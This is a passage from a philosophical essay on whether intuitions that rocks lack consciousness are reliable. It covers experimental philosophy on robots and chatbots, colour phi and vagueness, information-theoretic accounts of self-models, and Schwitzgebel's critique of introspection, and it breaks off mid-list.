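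Another experiment suggests that even the right material isn't enough for people to grant consciousness. Sytsma and Snater asked people to imagine that scientists had made an exact physical duplicate of their body, including the brain. On a seven-point scale, participants gave an average of 4.25 to the claim that the duplicate would feel pain when injured, and 3.98 to the claim that it would dream. A perfect duplicate would have the original's eyes, movements and flesh, so if people responded only to those, the scores should have been close to 7. Reuter points out that Sytsma and Snater didn't ask about purely physical attributes, so some participants may have doubted that such a copy would work at all.

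Rocks lack both the body and the behaviour, so these results don't show which matters more in their case. This may not make much difference to the debunking argument, because a rock would have no flesh or eyes whether or not it had experience.

### When people know how it works

The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking body until we could walk around inside it as in a mill. We would see parts pushing one another, he wrote, but nothing that could explain a perception. Adleberg (2013), in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, thinks that stories like this affect our intuitions through how they describe the system. When we can explain a thing's behaviour by its parts, we stop seeing it as an agent, and on the AGENCY model we are then not inclined to see it as conscious. Adleberg concludes that intuitions about such stories aren't a reliable guide, because describing a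 thing mechanically has no bearing on whether it is conscious.

One of her examples is Swampman, whom the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined as an exact copy of himself that forms when lightning strikes a dead tree. Davidson's friends would greet Swampman as Davidson and never doubt that he was conscious. Readers, who first hear of him as a collection of particles, are much less willing to accept that he is. At least one group must be wrong, and the two differ only in how they learned of him.

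But an irrelevant influence can make an intuition weaker evidence without making it worthless. Suppose that after reading a mechanical description, people deny consciousness to 95% of the systems that lack it but also to 50% of those that have it. The likelihood ratio of a denial for the claim that the system is conscious is then 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. A denial is therefore weak evidence against consciousness, and someone who began at even odds should become about 34% confident that the system is conscious. To show that these intuitions are no evidence, Adleberg would need the two rates to be equal.

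Adleberg accepts that it is reasonable to count our strong intuition about rocks against a theory that implies they are conscious, but it isn't obvious that she is entitled to. She thinks the AGENCY model is triggered, roughly, by behaviour without an obvious physical cause, and the causes of a rock's behaviour are nearly always obvious, as when it rolls because somebody kicked it. People understand rocks mechanically without a philosopher's prompting. She could reply that Swampman seems conscious to those who meet him in the ordinary way, while rocks seem unconscious however we meet them. But that might only mean that, with rocks, the influence she distrusts is always present.

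### The robot that saw red

All this assumes that people are judging whether a thing has experience. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) questioned whether people without philosophical training have that concept. Sytsma (2018) explains in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* that their test rests on the idea that if phenomenal consciousness is obvious to everyone before any theory, people should treat the standard examples of it alike.

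Participants read about either a human or Jimmy, a simple robot that doesn't look human. In one story, the agent had to find a red box among boxes of different colours and put it in front of a door. In the other, the red box gave the agent an electric shock, and the agent wouldn't move it again. Participants then rated whether the agent saw red or felt pain, from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes").

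| Question about the robot | Who answered | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Did it see red? | Non-philosophers | 5.15 |
| Did it see red? | People with philosophical training | 3.48 |
| Did it feel pain? | Non-philosophers | 2.54 |

The philosophers tended to deny that the robot saw red or felt pain. The non-philosophers thought it saw red but felt no pain, so they apparently weren't judging by whether there is something it is like to be in a state. Sytsma and Machery suggested that they were judging by whether the state had a pleasant or unpleasant quality. Sytsma later gave up that explanation and proposed that most people think colours belong to objects and pains belong to parts of the body.

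One objection is that "saw red" is ambiguous. It could mean having a red experience, or merely telling red from other colours, as a supermarket scanner might. Fiala, Arico and Nichols let participants choose among several descriptions of the robot, including "detected green" and "saw green". Given these options, only 28% (7 of 25) said the robot saw green, compared with 57% (16 of 28) who said this of a human.

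Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, thought the figure for the human was suspiciously low, because the story described a normal person who picked out a box by its colour, and nearly everybody should have agreed that he saw it. Sytsma repeated the test with 90 people and a blue box, and the share who agreed with "saw blue" rose to 42% for the robot and 67.5% for the human. When he then changed "saw blue" to "saw the blue box", slightly more than half agreed that the robot had. Sytsma and Ozdemir later asked whether the robot "experienced red", and the answers were much the same as for "saw red".

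The second of these results is less decisive than it looks, because most people may not use "experience" the way philosophers do. Reuter argues that English has no everyday word for phenomenal consciousness. In a large collection of American texts, "consciousness" appears 21,011 times, compared with 103,493 for "sadness". About 13,000 of the uses of "consciousness" are in academic articles and scientific blogs, and elsewhere the word often means being awake. In a database of children's conversations, "hurt" occurs 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times, but words such as "conscious" occur only once, when a nine-year-old was reading a story about a sick rabbit.

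Even "pain" may not refer to an experience. Reuter and Sytsma asked participants about a wounded soldier who feels nothing until the battle is over, and 70.2% said that during the battle he had a pain he didn't feel. When people who think this way say that a thing has pain, they don't necessarily mean that it experiences anything.

Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, thinks the experiments can't settle whether people have such a concept. Seeing red and feeling pain are both experiences, but they also have much else in common, such as being automatic and helping us survive. To show whether people recognise what all experiences share, a study would have to include the full range of them, including emotions, mental images and thoughts, as well as mental states that aren't experiences. None of the 16 papers Wyrwa checked did this. There is also some evidence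 that people do have the concept. Reuter reports that people group dreaming and vivid imagining with pain, which suggests that they may recognise experiences as a kind when they focus on what happens inside a person.

Wyrwa quotes Goff's claim that almost everyone believes there is nothing it is like to be a rock. Most people can't believe this if they have no concept of there being something it is like to be a thing. They would still believe that rocks don't see, feel pain or want anything, but a panpsychist can accept all of that. The intuition that rocks lack even bare experience might then be common only among people who have learned to ask whether rocks have it.

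### Children, and stones that are alive

In the 1920s, the psychologist Jean Piaget asked Swiss children whether things such as stones, clouds and bicycles could feel or know anything. He concluded that children go through four stages. Up to the age of about six or seven, they may attribute consciousness to anything that is active in some way. Later they restrict it to things that move, then to things that move by themselves, and, from about eleven or twelve, to animals. If he was right, the intuition that rocks are not conscious develops during childhood.

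Piaget asked children about many things that move or that they know little about, such as the sun and the wind. In the 1980s, Rochel Gelman, Elizabeth Spelke and others asked children as young as three simpler questions about more familiar things, and found much less animism. The age at which children stop attributing minds to objects therefore depends partly on the questions. Movement still plays an important role in both lines of research, and children at most of Piaget's stages are unlikely to attribute a mind to a stone lying on the ground.

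Adults in some cultures speak of stones as living things. The Ojibwa, or Anishinaabe, language divides nouns into animate and inanimate, and its word for a stone is animate. The anthropologist A. Irving Hallowell wanted to know whether speakers believed stones were alive or were only following the grammar, as French speakers do when they call a table "she". New Statesman (2007) reports that when Hallowell asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive, the man replied, "No, but some are."

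So the man wasn't simply following the grammar, which puts every stone in the same class. Hallowell's 1960 essay *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View* describes a stone that people said had rolled after the leader of a ceremony as he walked around the tent. Hallowell thought that the Ojibwa, like him, didn't see stones in general as alive, but that they were prepared to find that a particular stone was alive if it behaved that way.

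These stones fit the AGENCY model well, since a stone that follows a man around a tent has a distinctive motion and interacts with its surroundings. Anyone who believed they had seen this might conclude that the stone was alive. So the old man and a sceptical visitor could share an intuition about what makes a thing seem alive but disagree about what some stones do. The old man's answer is good evidence that people don't all judge stones alike, but weaker evidence that they would disagree about a stone that just lies there.

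Hallowell also asked about life, but being alive is different from having experiences. Most people think that trees are alive and feel nothing. Being a person doesn't imply having experiences either, since the law counts companies as persons. An online University of Pennsylvania archive of Ojibwe photographs and stories goes further, describing certain rocks as grandfathers and "animate beings with memories and stories to share". Having memories seems to require a mind. But the archive also explains that "grandfather" can refer to the man's great-grandfather, who put the rocks there, or to the spirit of the ancestors, so it isn't clear whether the memories belong to the stone or to a spirit present in it. Either way, this differs from the bare experience, without thoughts or memories, that Signer attributed to every rock.

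Gray and colleagues could say little about other cultures because 78% of their respondents were white and 70% were Christian. They did compare groups within the sample, such as men with women and dog owners with everyone else. Of 234 comparisons, 23 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 12 at the usual 5% threshold. Respondents with stronger religious beliefs attributed more Agency to God and less to dogs and chimpanzees. These effects are modest and concern beings that people already disagree about.

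### What philosophers think

Philosophers at least know what the question means. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which drew about 1,800 responses, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked them which kinds of beings have some conscious members, and let them choose as many as they liked. The figures are the approximate percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Kind of being | Per cent |
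|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95 |
| Cats | 89 |
| Newborn babies | 84 |
| Fish | 65 |
| Future AI systems | 39 |
| Flies | 35 |
| Worms | 24 |
| Plants | 7 |
| Current AI systems | 3 |
| Particles | 2 |

Rocks weren't on the list, but the answers suggest how philosophers would have responded to a question about them. Apart from the AI systems, the order closely matches Roelofs and Buchanan's ranking. Philosophers are seriously divided about fish and flies, but hardly any think particles are conscious. The 2% who do may not all be convinced panpsychists, since 5% didn't affirm that adult humans are conscious, presumably because they had some objection to the question.

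We usually have reason to believe what a large majority of experts believe, because they have evidence that other people lack. Philosophers have no special observations of particles. They do know the arguments for panpsychism, and most of them evidently aren't convinced. But if they reject the arguments because particles seem mindless to them, their agreement adds little support to that intuition, because their judgments all depend on it.

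### Chatbots

Artificial systems separate cues to consciousness that normally occur together. A chatbot has no eyes, body or movements, but it answers questions and can describe feelings. Some cues therefore suggest that it is conscious and others that it isn't, and people's judgements differ.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, with perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median researcher thought there was a 1% chance that any AI system already had it, and the median member of the public said 5%. The means were higher, at 12% and 16%, because a minority in each group gave high probabilities. The median estimates of the chance that AI would have it by 2100 were 70% and 60%.

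Adleberg's argument suggests that people who build AI systems should be the least willing to see minds in them. Consistent with this, most researchers didn't think an AI would need subjective experience for any of the listed tasks, while most of the public thought it would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. But the researchers' median probability that AI systems will never have subjective experience was 10%, compared with 25% for the public. Knowing how AI systems work doesn't seem to make people generally reluctant to attribute experience to them.

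In a 2024 survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, most of the 300 US participants attributed at least some possibility of experience to ChatGPT. This may be compatible with the public's 5%, since a person who thinks there is a 5% chance also attributes some possibility. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, says that in this survey and another, most participants claimed that ChatGPT was conscious. That appears to contradict the 5%, but it is a stronger claim than Colombatto and Fleming reported. They also found that people who used ChatGPT more often tended to attribute more experience to it. Using it may have made them see a mind in it, or those who already saw one may have used it more.

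Peters also doubts that such answers always express beliefs. He lists ten attitudes that could lead someone to say "this chatbot is conscious", from strategic pretence to delusion. Some respondents may give the answer they think the researcher expects, and others may be playing along, as people do with cartoon characters. Likewise, someone who says in a survey that a stone has feelings may not mean it, and an emphatic "no" may partly express a wish not to sound foolish.

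Respondents expect AI systems to become more likely to have experience over the century, presumably because they expect the systems to do more. Nobody expects that of rocks, so even if a rock has bare experience, its future behaviour is unlikely to change people's minds in the way that better chatbots might.

### Stillness under anaesthetic

Researchers can measure how strongly movement or conversation affects people's judgements about consciousness. To check whether those judgements are accurate, they would have to test them on cases where the answer is known.

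Surgical patients often receive both an anaesthetic and a drug that paralyses their muscles. Very occasionally the anaesthetic fails, and the patient lies awake, unable to move or speak, and later describes what happened. Anyone judging by movement would have thought this patient unconscious. The drug keeps awake and unconscious patients equally still, so stillness has a likelihood ratio of about 1 here, though it would be evidence of unconsciousness in a patient who hadn't received the drug.

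A rock, like the paralysed patient, would lie still whatever it experienced. But we know the patient was conscious because she tells us afterwards, and we also know that she has a working brain. A rock never gives such a report, and people don't agree on what else to examine.

The cues may still be very reliable for animals. When a dog yelps after someone steps on its paw, the processes that make it yelp are probably closely connected with its pain. Rocks lack such processes, and Frankish and the panpsychists disagree about whether that rules out all experience or only experience like a dog's. Both sides would predict that people find the dog conscious and the rock mindless, so we couldn't learn which side is right by surveying what people find obvious.

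## Why a mind's model of itself is imprecise

To show how roughly people know their own experience, Signer noted that Kennaway couldn't say exactly when his experience changed from red to blue. Probably nobody could. But this kind of failure may have little to do with self-knowledge, since a man who can't name the exact day he became middle-aged may still remember every detail of his life.

### A screen that fades from red to blue

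Suppose a screen fades from red through purple to blue over one minute. It passes through 600 shades, one every tenth of a second, and a viewer can't tell neighbouring shades apart. Afterwards we ask her when the screen stopped looking red. She says "maybe twenty seconds in", but she has no idea whether it was at shade 200 or shade 201.

If two shades look the same and one looks red, it seems undeniable that the other does too. Shade 1 looks red and looks the same as shade 2, so shade 2 looks red, and by the same reasoning so does shade 3. After 599 such steps, we reach the false conclusion that the final blue shade looks red. Philosophers call this argument a sorites, from the Greek for "heap", because one can argue in the same way that a single grain of sand is a heap.

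At least three things could explain why the viewer can't name the moment. The word "red" may be vague, her self-model may be too coarse to register the moment, or there may be no exact moment to register.

The least surprising explanation is that the word "red" is vague. It may have no exact boundary, just as "bald" has none. The viewer's difficulty would then come from the English word, and she could know precisely how all 600 shades looked to her and still not know where "red" stops.

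The philosopher Delia Graff Fara developed a theory of this kind in her thesis, *The Phenomena of Vagueness*. She argued that a vague word can express different properties on different occasions, but that if two things are relevantly similar on a given occasion, the word applies to both or to neither. Shades 200 and 201 are relevantly similar when the viewer compares them, so "red" applies to both or to neither. The word may still have a boundary, but not between the two shades the viewer is comparing. Fara didn't extend this solution to puzzles about how things look, which can arise even without a colour word.

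### Shades that look the same

We can avoid the word "red" by asking the viewer only whether two shades look different. Philosophers call a series of experiences a "phenomenal continuum" if a person can tell the first from the last but can't tell any experience from the next. Speaks (2009), in *Intentionalism and phenomenal continua*, notes that it is controversial whether such a series is possible, because any long series of this kind contains one with just three members.

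Suppose shades 2 to 30 all look the same as shade 1, and shade 31 is the first to look different. Then shade 1 looks the same as shade 30, and shade 30 looks the same as shade 31, but shade 1 doesn't look the same as shade 31. The exact numbers don't matter, since some shade has to be the first that looks different from shade 1.

In *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001), Fara argued that if the first and last shades of the fade look different, some neighbouring shades must also look different, whether or not anybody notices. If two things look the same, then the way they look is the same. So if shade 1 looks the way shade 30 looks, and shade 30 looks the way shade 31 looks, shades 1 and 31 must look the same too. If every shade looked the same as the next, the first and last would therefore look the same.

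The fade can look smooth even if no stretch of it looks uniform in colour, according to Fara in a passage quoted by the blog post *Tolerance and Continuity* (2009). On her definition, a change looks continuous if, for any amount of change we choose, every narrow enough region appears to change by less than that amount. A smooth ramp, for example, has no flat sections, but the shorter the section, the less it rises.

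Fara's critics think she underestimates the limits of human perception. In *Perceptual Indiscriminability*, De Clercq and Horsten (2004) argue that our powers of discrimination are finite and that this is enough to make phenomenal continua possible. They defend an earlier proof by the philosopher Crispin Wright that, if such continua are possible, a person can be able to tell A from C but not A from B or B from C.

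Both sides may be partly right, because two experiences might differ even if we can't tell them apart. Suppose a balance tips only for differences of a gram or more, and three bags of flour weigh 100, 100.6 and 101.2 grams. The first bag balances the second and the second balances the third, but the first doesn't balance the third. Each bag has a definite weight, and the odd result comes from the balance's limited sensitivity. If introspection works like the balance, neighbouring shades could look slightly different to a viewer even though she can't tell that they do.

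*Sensations Swatches* (2003) defends a position of this kind. It accepts that sensations exist but denies that people can always make justified judgements about all the properties of their sensations. It supports this with the old problem of the speckled hen, in which a person can picture a hen with many speckles without being able to say how many.

Fara's argument gives this position some support. If the viewer can't tell *any* neighbouring shades apart, and some of them look different to her, then she is missing at least one difference in her own experience. But it's hard to show that she can't tell any of them apart. Over thousands of trials she might pick the bluer of two neighbours 51% of the time, which would mean a faint difference affects her answers.

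Her eyes could also be the problem. If they respond in exactly the same way to shades 30 and 31, she has the same experience twice and is right to report no change.

### Whether there was an exact moment

A more radical explanation is that the viewer can't find the exact moment because there wasn't one. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neuropsychologist Marcel Kinsbourne defended a view like this about very short periods, based partly on an illusion called colour phi.

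When two spots flash in quick succession a short distance apart, people see a single spot move from one place to the other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. Kolers and Michael von Grünau tried it and published their results in 1976. People shown a red spot and, 200 milliseconds later, a green one reported seeing a red spot move and abruptly turn green partway across. They could use a pointer to show where they saw the colour change.

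People therefore seem to see the spot turn green before the green flash happens. The brain can't predict that the second flash will be green, so it must produce the change of colour after detecting that flash. Dennett and Kinsbourne compare two accounts of how it might do this.

On one account, the brain delays the experience until it has processed both flashes and added the movement and the change of colour. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this "Stalinesque", after Stalin's show trials, where the public saw a staged event and could report it accurately. On the other account, the person experiences a red flash and then a green flash, with no movement, and a moment later a false memory replaces that experience. They call this "Orwellian", after the officials in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* who rewrite history.

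Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that asking people to press a button as soon as they experience red can't settle whether the Stalinesque account is true. They say people would press it about equally fast whether or not a green spot followed, which seems to leave no time for a delay of 200 milliseconds. But a supporter of the Stalinesque account can say that the brain detected the red spot and started the button press before the person experienced anything. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that each account can explain any result in this way. The person can't settle the matter either, since she would have the same memory under either account.

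They conclude that the two accounts differ only in wording. To choose between them, we would have to know whether the brain added the change of colour before or after the information became conscious. But no single place in the brain receives all the information, so nothing marks the point at which it becomes conscious, and which event came first might depend on where in the brain we look.

Dennett and Kinsbourne also explain how the brain can learn of events in one order and represent them in another. British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans 15 days after a peace treaty was signed in Belgium, because the news hadn't reached them. An officer in Calcutta might have heard about the battle before he heard about the treaty, but he could still work out the correct order from the dates on the letters. Similarly, the brain can represent the spot as turning green midway even though it formed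 that representation after the second flash.

Even if no evidence could decide between two accounts, one of them may still be true. In *The color phi phenomenon*, Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021) argue that if perception is physical, brain activity must at some point reflect the colour phi illusion. They simulated a network of simple, randomly connected artificial neurons and found that it produced a version of the illusion without being trained to. They suggest that the illusion is a by-product of how such networks process signals and isn't in itself related to consciousness.

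This result doesn't refute Dennett and Kinsbourne, who accept that brain events happen at exact times but deny that any of those times is when the experience begins. Keuninckx and Cleeremans had also not yet compared their models with results from human experiments. Whether there is a fact about the timing of colour phi that can't be discovered, or no fact at all, remains a philosophical question.

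The answer makes little difference to the minute-long fade. Dennett and Kinsbourne think that ordinary ideas about timing fail only over periods of up to several hundred milliseconds. They don't doubt those ideas over longer periods. If a surgeon implanted a false memory on Monday of your seeing a woman at Sunday's party, it would still be true that you didn't see her on Sunday. If the viewer hesitates over a range of five seconds, the failure of exact timing can explain only a small part of that range.

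### Why the example isn't enough

Signer's example therefore doesn't prove that anyone's self-model is imprecise. If "red" has no exact boundary, or an experience has no exact beginning, an accurate self-model wouldn't include one. Signer also asked for an exact *time*, which a person could get wrong because of a poor sense of time, even if she knew precisely what each experience was like.

Failing to notice a change is a different problem. *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* describes 55 videos designed to make viewers miss a very slow colour change in part of a picture. Someone who misses the change can't say when it happened, but only because she doesn't know that it happened. Her mistake is about the picture, and not necessarily about her experience.

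Better evidence would come from cases where we have independent reason to think that a person's brain contains information she can't report. Dennett and Kinsbourne mention one, which Robert Efron studied in 1973. He used pairs of sounds, flashes or vibrations that had the same two parts in opposite orders. People could easily tell the two members of a pair apart, even when the parts were much too close together in time for them to say which came first. Their brains must therefore have been affected by information about the order that they couldn't report.

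Even so, Efron's listeners may not have been wrong about their experience. The two sounds may have seemed different without either seeming to have a first and a second part. Similarly, a person can taste that two soups are different without knowing that the cook added the salt first in one of them. Efron's result shows that people can't report everything their brains use, but it doesn't show that they misdescribe what they experience.

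### The attention schema

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has proposed a general reason why people's self-models leave so much out. His attention schema theory applies an idea from the study of movement to the mind. To control an arm, the brain uses a simplified model of the arm's shape, position and motion, which researchers call the body schema. Graziano thinks the brain has a similar model of its own attention. His argument runs roughly as follows:

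1. The brain receives more signals than it can fully process, so it processes some of them more deeply than others. This is attention.
2. A system can control something better if it has a model of it.
3. So a brain that controls its attention probably has a model of it, which Graziano calls the attention schema.
4. The model doesn't need to describe the neurons involved. Keeping track of them would take time and energy without improving control, so the brain uses a simple sketch of what it is attending to and what is likely to result.
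5. People rely on this sketch when they describe their own minds. Because it leaves out the mechanism, they describe their attention as an inner awareness that seems to have no physical basis.

Graziano and his colleagues have looked for evidence that control of attention depends on such a model. In 2016, Taylor Webb, Hope Kean and Graziano reported an experiment in which a second image prevented people from noticing a visual cue. The cue still attracted their attention, but their attention was less stable over time than when they were aware of the cue. We would expect this if awareness of a thing is part of a model that helps control attention to it. But a cue that people don't notice may also produce a weaker signal in the brain, which could explain the less stable attention without any such model.

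In 2021, Andrew Wilterson and Graziano trained an artificial neural network to track a moving object with a movable "spotlight" of attention. The network learned the task when it had a simple representation of the spotlight's state. Its performance fell sharply when they removed that representation after training, and the task was harder to learn for a network that never had it. This supports step 2, though it doesn't show that human brains contain such a model.

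Neither experiment tests step 4, which matters most here. Testing it would require comparing a simple model of attention with a detailed one and finding that the benefits of the extra detail don't outweigh its drawbacks. Step 4 is still plausible. A driver needs to know the car's speed and how much fuel is left, but a display of the pressure in each cylinder would only distract them.

If Graziano is right, people's self-models are rough, as Signer claimed, but this doesn't help Signer's case for conscious rocks. On Graziano's theory, people believe they have a mysterious inner awareness because their brains contain this rough model. A rock has no attention to control and nothing that would make it believe anything about itself. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, cite Graziano among those who think consciousness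 is an illusion. On that view, once we have explained why people claim to have this awareness, there is no further experience to look for in a rock.

### Information lost between a state and a report

Ji and colleagues offer a different explanation, which doesn't depend on how the brain controls attention. They start from the common impressions that experience is full of detail and that we can't put all of it into words. They treat the amount of detail as the amount of information in a conscious state, and the part we can't express as the information lost in later processing.

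We can describe the state of a brain at one moment as a long list of numbers, one for the activity of each neuron. The connections between the neurons determine how the numbers change. Some patterns of activity, called "attractors", are stable, and the brain tends to settle into one whenever it starts from a similar pattern. In the same way, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and afterwards we can see which bowl it landed in but not where it started.

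Attractors are useful because a stable pattern can hold a memory briefly. A word such as "red" can identify a pattern without describing it, and can later help the brain return to it. But if several slightly different experiences lead to the same pattern, the person can no longer recover the differences between them.

We can measure this loss with a quantity called conditional entropy. Let $X$ be the original state and $Y$ the report. Before we hear the report, our uncertainty about the state, in bits, is

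$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

After we hear it, the uncertainty that remains on average is

$$H(X \mid Y) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 p(x \mid y).$$

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that could equally well go either way.

Suppose a person can be in any of 16 equally likely states, one for each of 16 shades. Identifying her state $X$ takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. She has four colour words, and each covers four shades. If she says "red", four equally likely states remain, and identifying hers takes another $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The same is true of the other three words, so if $Y$ is the word she uses, $H(X \mid Y) = 2$ bits. Her report therefore conveys 2 of the 4 bits.

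The loss also depends on how she matches words to shades. If one word covered 13 shades and each of the other three covered one, the average loss would be $\tfrac{13}{16}\log_2 13$, or about 3 bits. If she chose among her four words at random, we would learn nothing about the shade, and the loss would be all 4 bits.

The loss can also happen in stages. Suppose the 16 states leave only eight patterns in her memory, one for every two shades, and she uses one word for every two patterns. She loses one bit when the states are stored in memory and another when she describes them. Learning a separate word for every pattern would recover the second bit, but no vocabulary could recover the first, because it is no longer in her memory.

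This is why a vague report doesn't prove that a person has a rough self-model. She may know exactly which shade she saw but have no word for it. We could check by asking her to point to it on a chart of the 16 shades. If she always chose correctly, the 2 missing bits would have been lost only in her choice of words. If she could do this immediately but not ten seconds later, the problem would be her memory.

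Ji and colleagues add that a listener's brain may respond to the same words differently from the speaker's. They prove a mathematical result in which communication loses more of an experience the more two people differ in how they process information. This supports Kennaway's suspicion that his own case is a poor guide to what other people mean.

They also suggest that the brain can estimate roughly how much information it has lost, which would explain why people feel there is more to an experience than they can say. The person with four colour words could know that each word covers several shades, and so be sure that "red" doesn't fully describe what she saw.

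*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) roughly estimates that the optic nerve carries tens of millions of bits per second, while people can consciously report at most a few hundred. At 10 million bits in and 300 out, a report could contain about one bit for every 33,000 that enter. According to the paper, this loss bothers people because they want others to understand them, and words always leave something out.

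But much of what passes through the optic nerve may never be experienced, so this ratio doesn't measure how much experience people fail to report. A phone that labels a photograph "cat" also discards nearly all the picture's information, but few people would infer that the phone has an experience it can't describe. Ji and colleagues don't rely on an exact definition of conscious experience, and they offer their model to both sides of the debate about whether people experience more than they can report.

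### Why no observer can record everything

More memory and a better vocabulary could not eliminate these losses entirely. The physicist Thomas Breuer proved in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer.

Suppose a box contains three switches, each either up or down, so the box has eight possible states. An observer inside the box uses two of the switches to keep a record of the box's state. The record can take only four forms, so at least one of them must correspond to more than one state. Adding a fourth switch to the record doesn't help, because the record can then take eight forms but the box has 16 states.

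Breuer's result holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system changes. But it requires that the observer be only part of the system, and that the rest be able to vary while the observer stays the same. If the third switch always copied the first, for example, the box would have only four possible states, and a record made of two switches could distinguish them all.

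Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion about the observer alone. He uses a diagonal argument, a type of proof in which a system's answer to a question about itself makes that answer false. For example, a screen that can display only "yes" or "no" cannot correctly answer whether it is displaying "no". If it displays "no", the correct answer is "yes", and if it displays "yes", the correct answer is "no". Anyone looking at the screen can answer the question easily. Aerts infers that no observer can perfectly observe his own state.

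These theorems show that a complete self-model is impossible, but not that the incompleteness is large or that it affects experience. A brain could satisfy Breuer's theorem by failing to distinguish two states that differ only in the position of one molecule. If a person's experience depends on a small part of her brain's activity, the rest of the brain could in principle contain an exact model of that part. The theorems would not prevent her from knowing precisely how all 600 shades on the screen looked.

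The theorems also don't help us decide which things are conscious, because they apply to a thermostat with a memory chip as much as to a person. A rock has no record that lets it distinguish any of its own states, whether or not it has bare experience.

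## How accurate introspective reports are in experiments

Everything a person reports from her self-model could be right even if the model leaves out a great deal. But Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007) that most people make large and lasting mistakes about basic features of their current experience, even when they reflect calmly and carefully.

Many psychologists already accepted that people often don't know why they do things, such as why they picked one pair of socks over another. Schwitzgebel claims that we're also bad at introspecting about things that seem much easier to know, such as how the socks look to us now or how our backs feel as we sit. He still thinks we need introspection, both to live well and to study the mind.

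### Anger about the dishes

Schwitzgebel begins with emotion. He asks whether joy always feels the same or is sometimes a thrill and sometimes a warmth in the chest, and whether the experience of anger is just the experience of a tense and heated body or includes something more. Most people can say at once how many wheels a car has, but they hesitate over these questions. Schwitzgebel finds that the experience of emotion itself isn't clear to him, and he doesn't think people hesitate merely because they lack the words, as someone may for an exact shade of orange.

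He also describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger in himself, finds none, and denies it. He thinks she is usually right in such cases because she reads his face better than he introspects.

But his face is evidence that he was angry, not that he *felt* angry. He could have been in an angry state, ready to snap at someone, without experiencing anger at that moment. Schwitzgebel doubts that this explains every such case, and he is probably right, but the example doesn't show which cases need another explanation.

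Bayne suggests in *Introspective Insecurity* that some questions about emotion are hard because they have no neat answer. The feelings that go with boredom, anxiety and irritation may overlap, so someone who feels a mixture of them could be well aware of how she feels and still not know which of the three words to use. This is a good explanation of why she might struggle to name her emotion, but a weaker one of why she might struggle to say whether her anger is entirely a bodily feeling, since if she were well aware of the mixture, she should be able to say whether anything in it wasn't bodily.

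### A playing card at arm's length

Schwitzgebel's best-known example is about vision. When people look at a desk, most tell him that a wide area of it appears sharp and detailed at any one moment. He asks them to try an exercise that Daniel Dennett devised:

1. Draw a playing card without looking at it.
2. Fix your eyes on a point straight ahead, and hold the card at arm's length just outside your field of view.
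3. Without moving your eyes, slowly bring the card towards the centre.
4. Notice when you can tell its colour, its suit and its value.

A playing card has to come very close to the centre of people's vision before they can tell a jack from a queen. People see fine detail only within about one or two degrees of the point they are looking at, an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length.

Schwitzgebel grants that this tests eyesight rather than experience, since background knowledge might sharpen a person's experience of things her eyes can't resolve. So he adds a second exercise, in which people let their eyes move over the cover of a book while they attend to how the *rest* of the cover looks. Most people he has spoken to end up saying that the clear area is tiny and moves around quickly against a vague background, and that they were wrong before.

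He has a plausible explanation for the mistake. When you wonder whether the stapler looks clear, you look at it, and it does. The same happens with the pen and the mouse pad, so you conclude that they all look clear at once. A child could similarly conclude that the light in the fridge is always on, because it is on whenever she opens the door.

Perhaps people were right the first time, and the exercise misled them. Schwitzgebel replies that his conclusion would still hold, because they would then be wrong *now*, after calm and careful reflection on a current experience. The argument is clever, and I think it succeeds if people really changed their minds about their experience. But the evidence that they did is informal. It comes from conversations with an unstated number of people, led by Schwitzgebel, who has his own view on the question and says he hopes he hasn't browbeaten them.

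Bayne distinguishes two judgements that the exercise does not separate: a direct report on one experience ("I see this card in sharp detail") and a generalisation from many glances ("A wide area always looks sharp to me"). When the card is just off centre, nobody claims to see it in detail, so the direct reports are accurate and only the generalisation is false. Schwitzgebel also has to trust the direct reports to show that the generalisation is false. He could answer that people at their desks think they are describing how the desk looks at that moment, not generalising from past glances, and that they describe it wrongly.

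### Seventeen votes to eight

In 2002 a group of philosophers of mind at a summer seminar in Santa Cruz spent a week on questions that included whether thinking has an experience of its own. When you remember where your keys are, you may picture the kitchen table or silently say "on the table". The question was whether the experience of thinking includes anything more than such images, words and accompanying feelings. At the end of the week, 17 voted that it does and 8 that it doesn't.

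If the question has one answer for everybody, at least 8 of the 25 were wrong, or 32%. Either the 8 had failed to find something that they experience all day long, or the 17 had invented a whole category of experience. Schwitzgebel infers error from disagreements like this one in roughly four steps:

1. People reach opposite judgements about their experience after careful reflection.
2. If they are all right, their experiences must differ enormously.
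3. But their bodies and behaviour are very similar. Feet and livers vary from person to person within narrow limits, and we would need a special reason to think that experience varies far more.
4. So some of the people are probably wrong.

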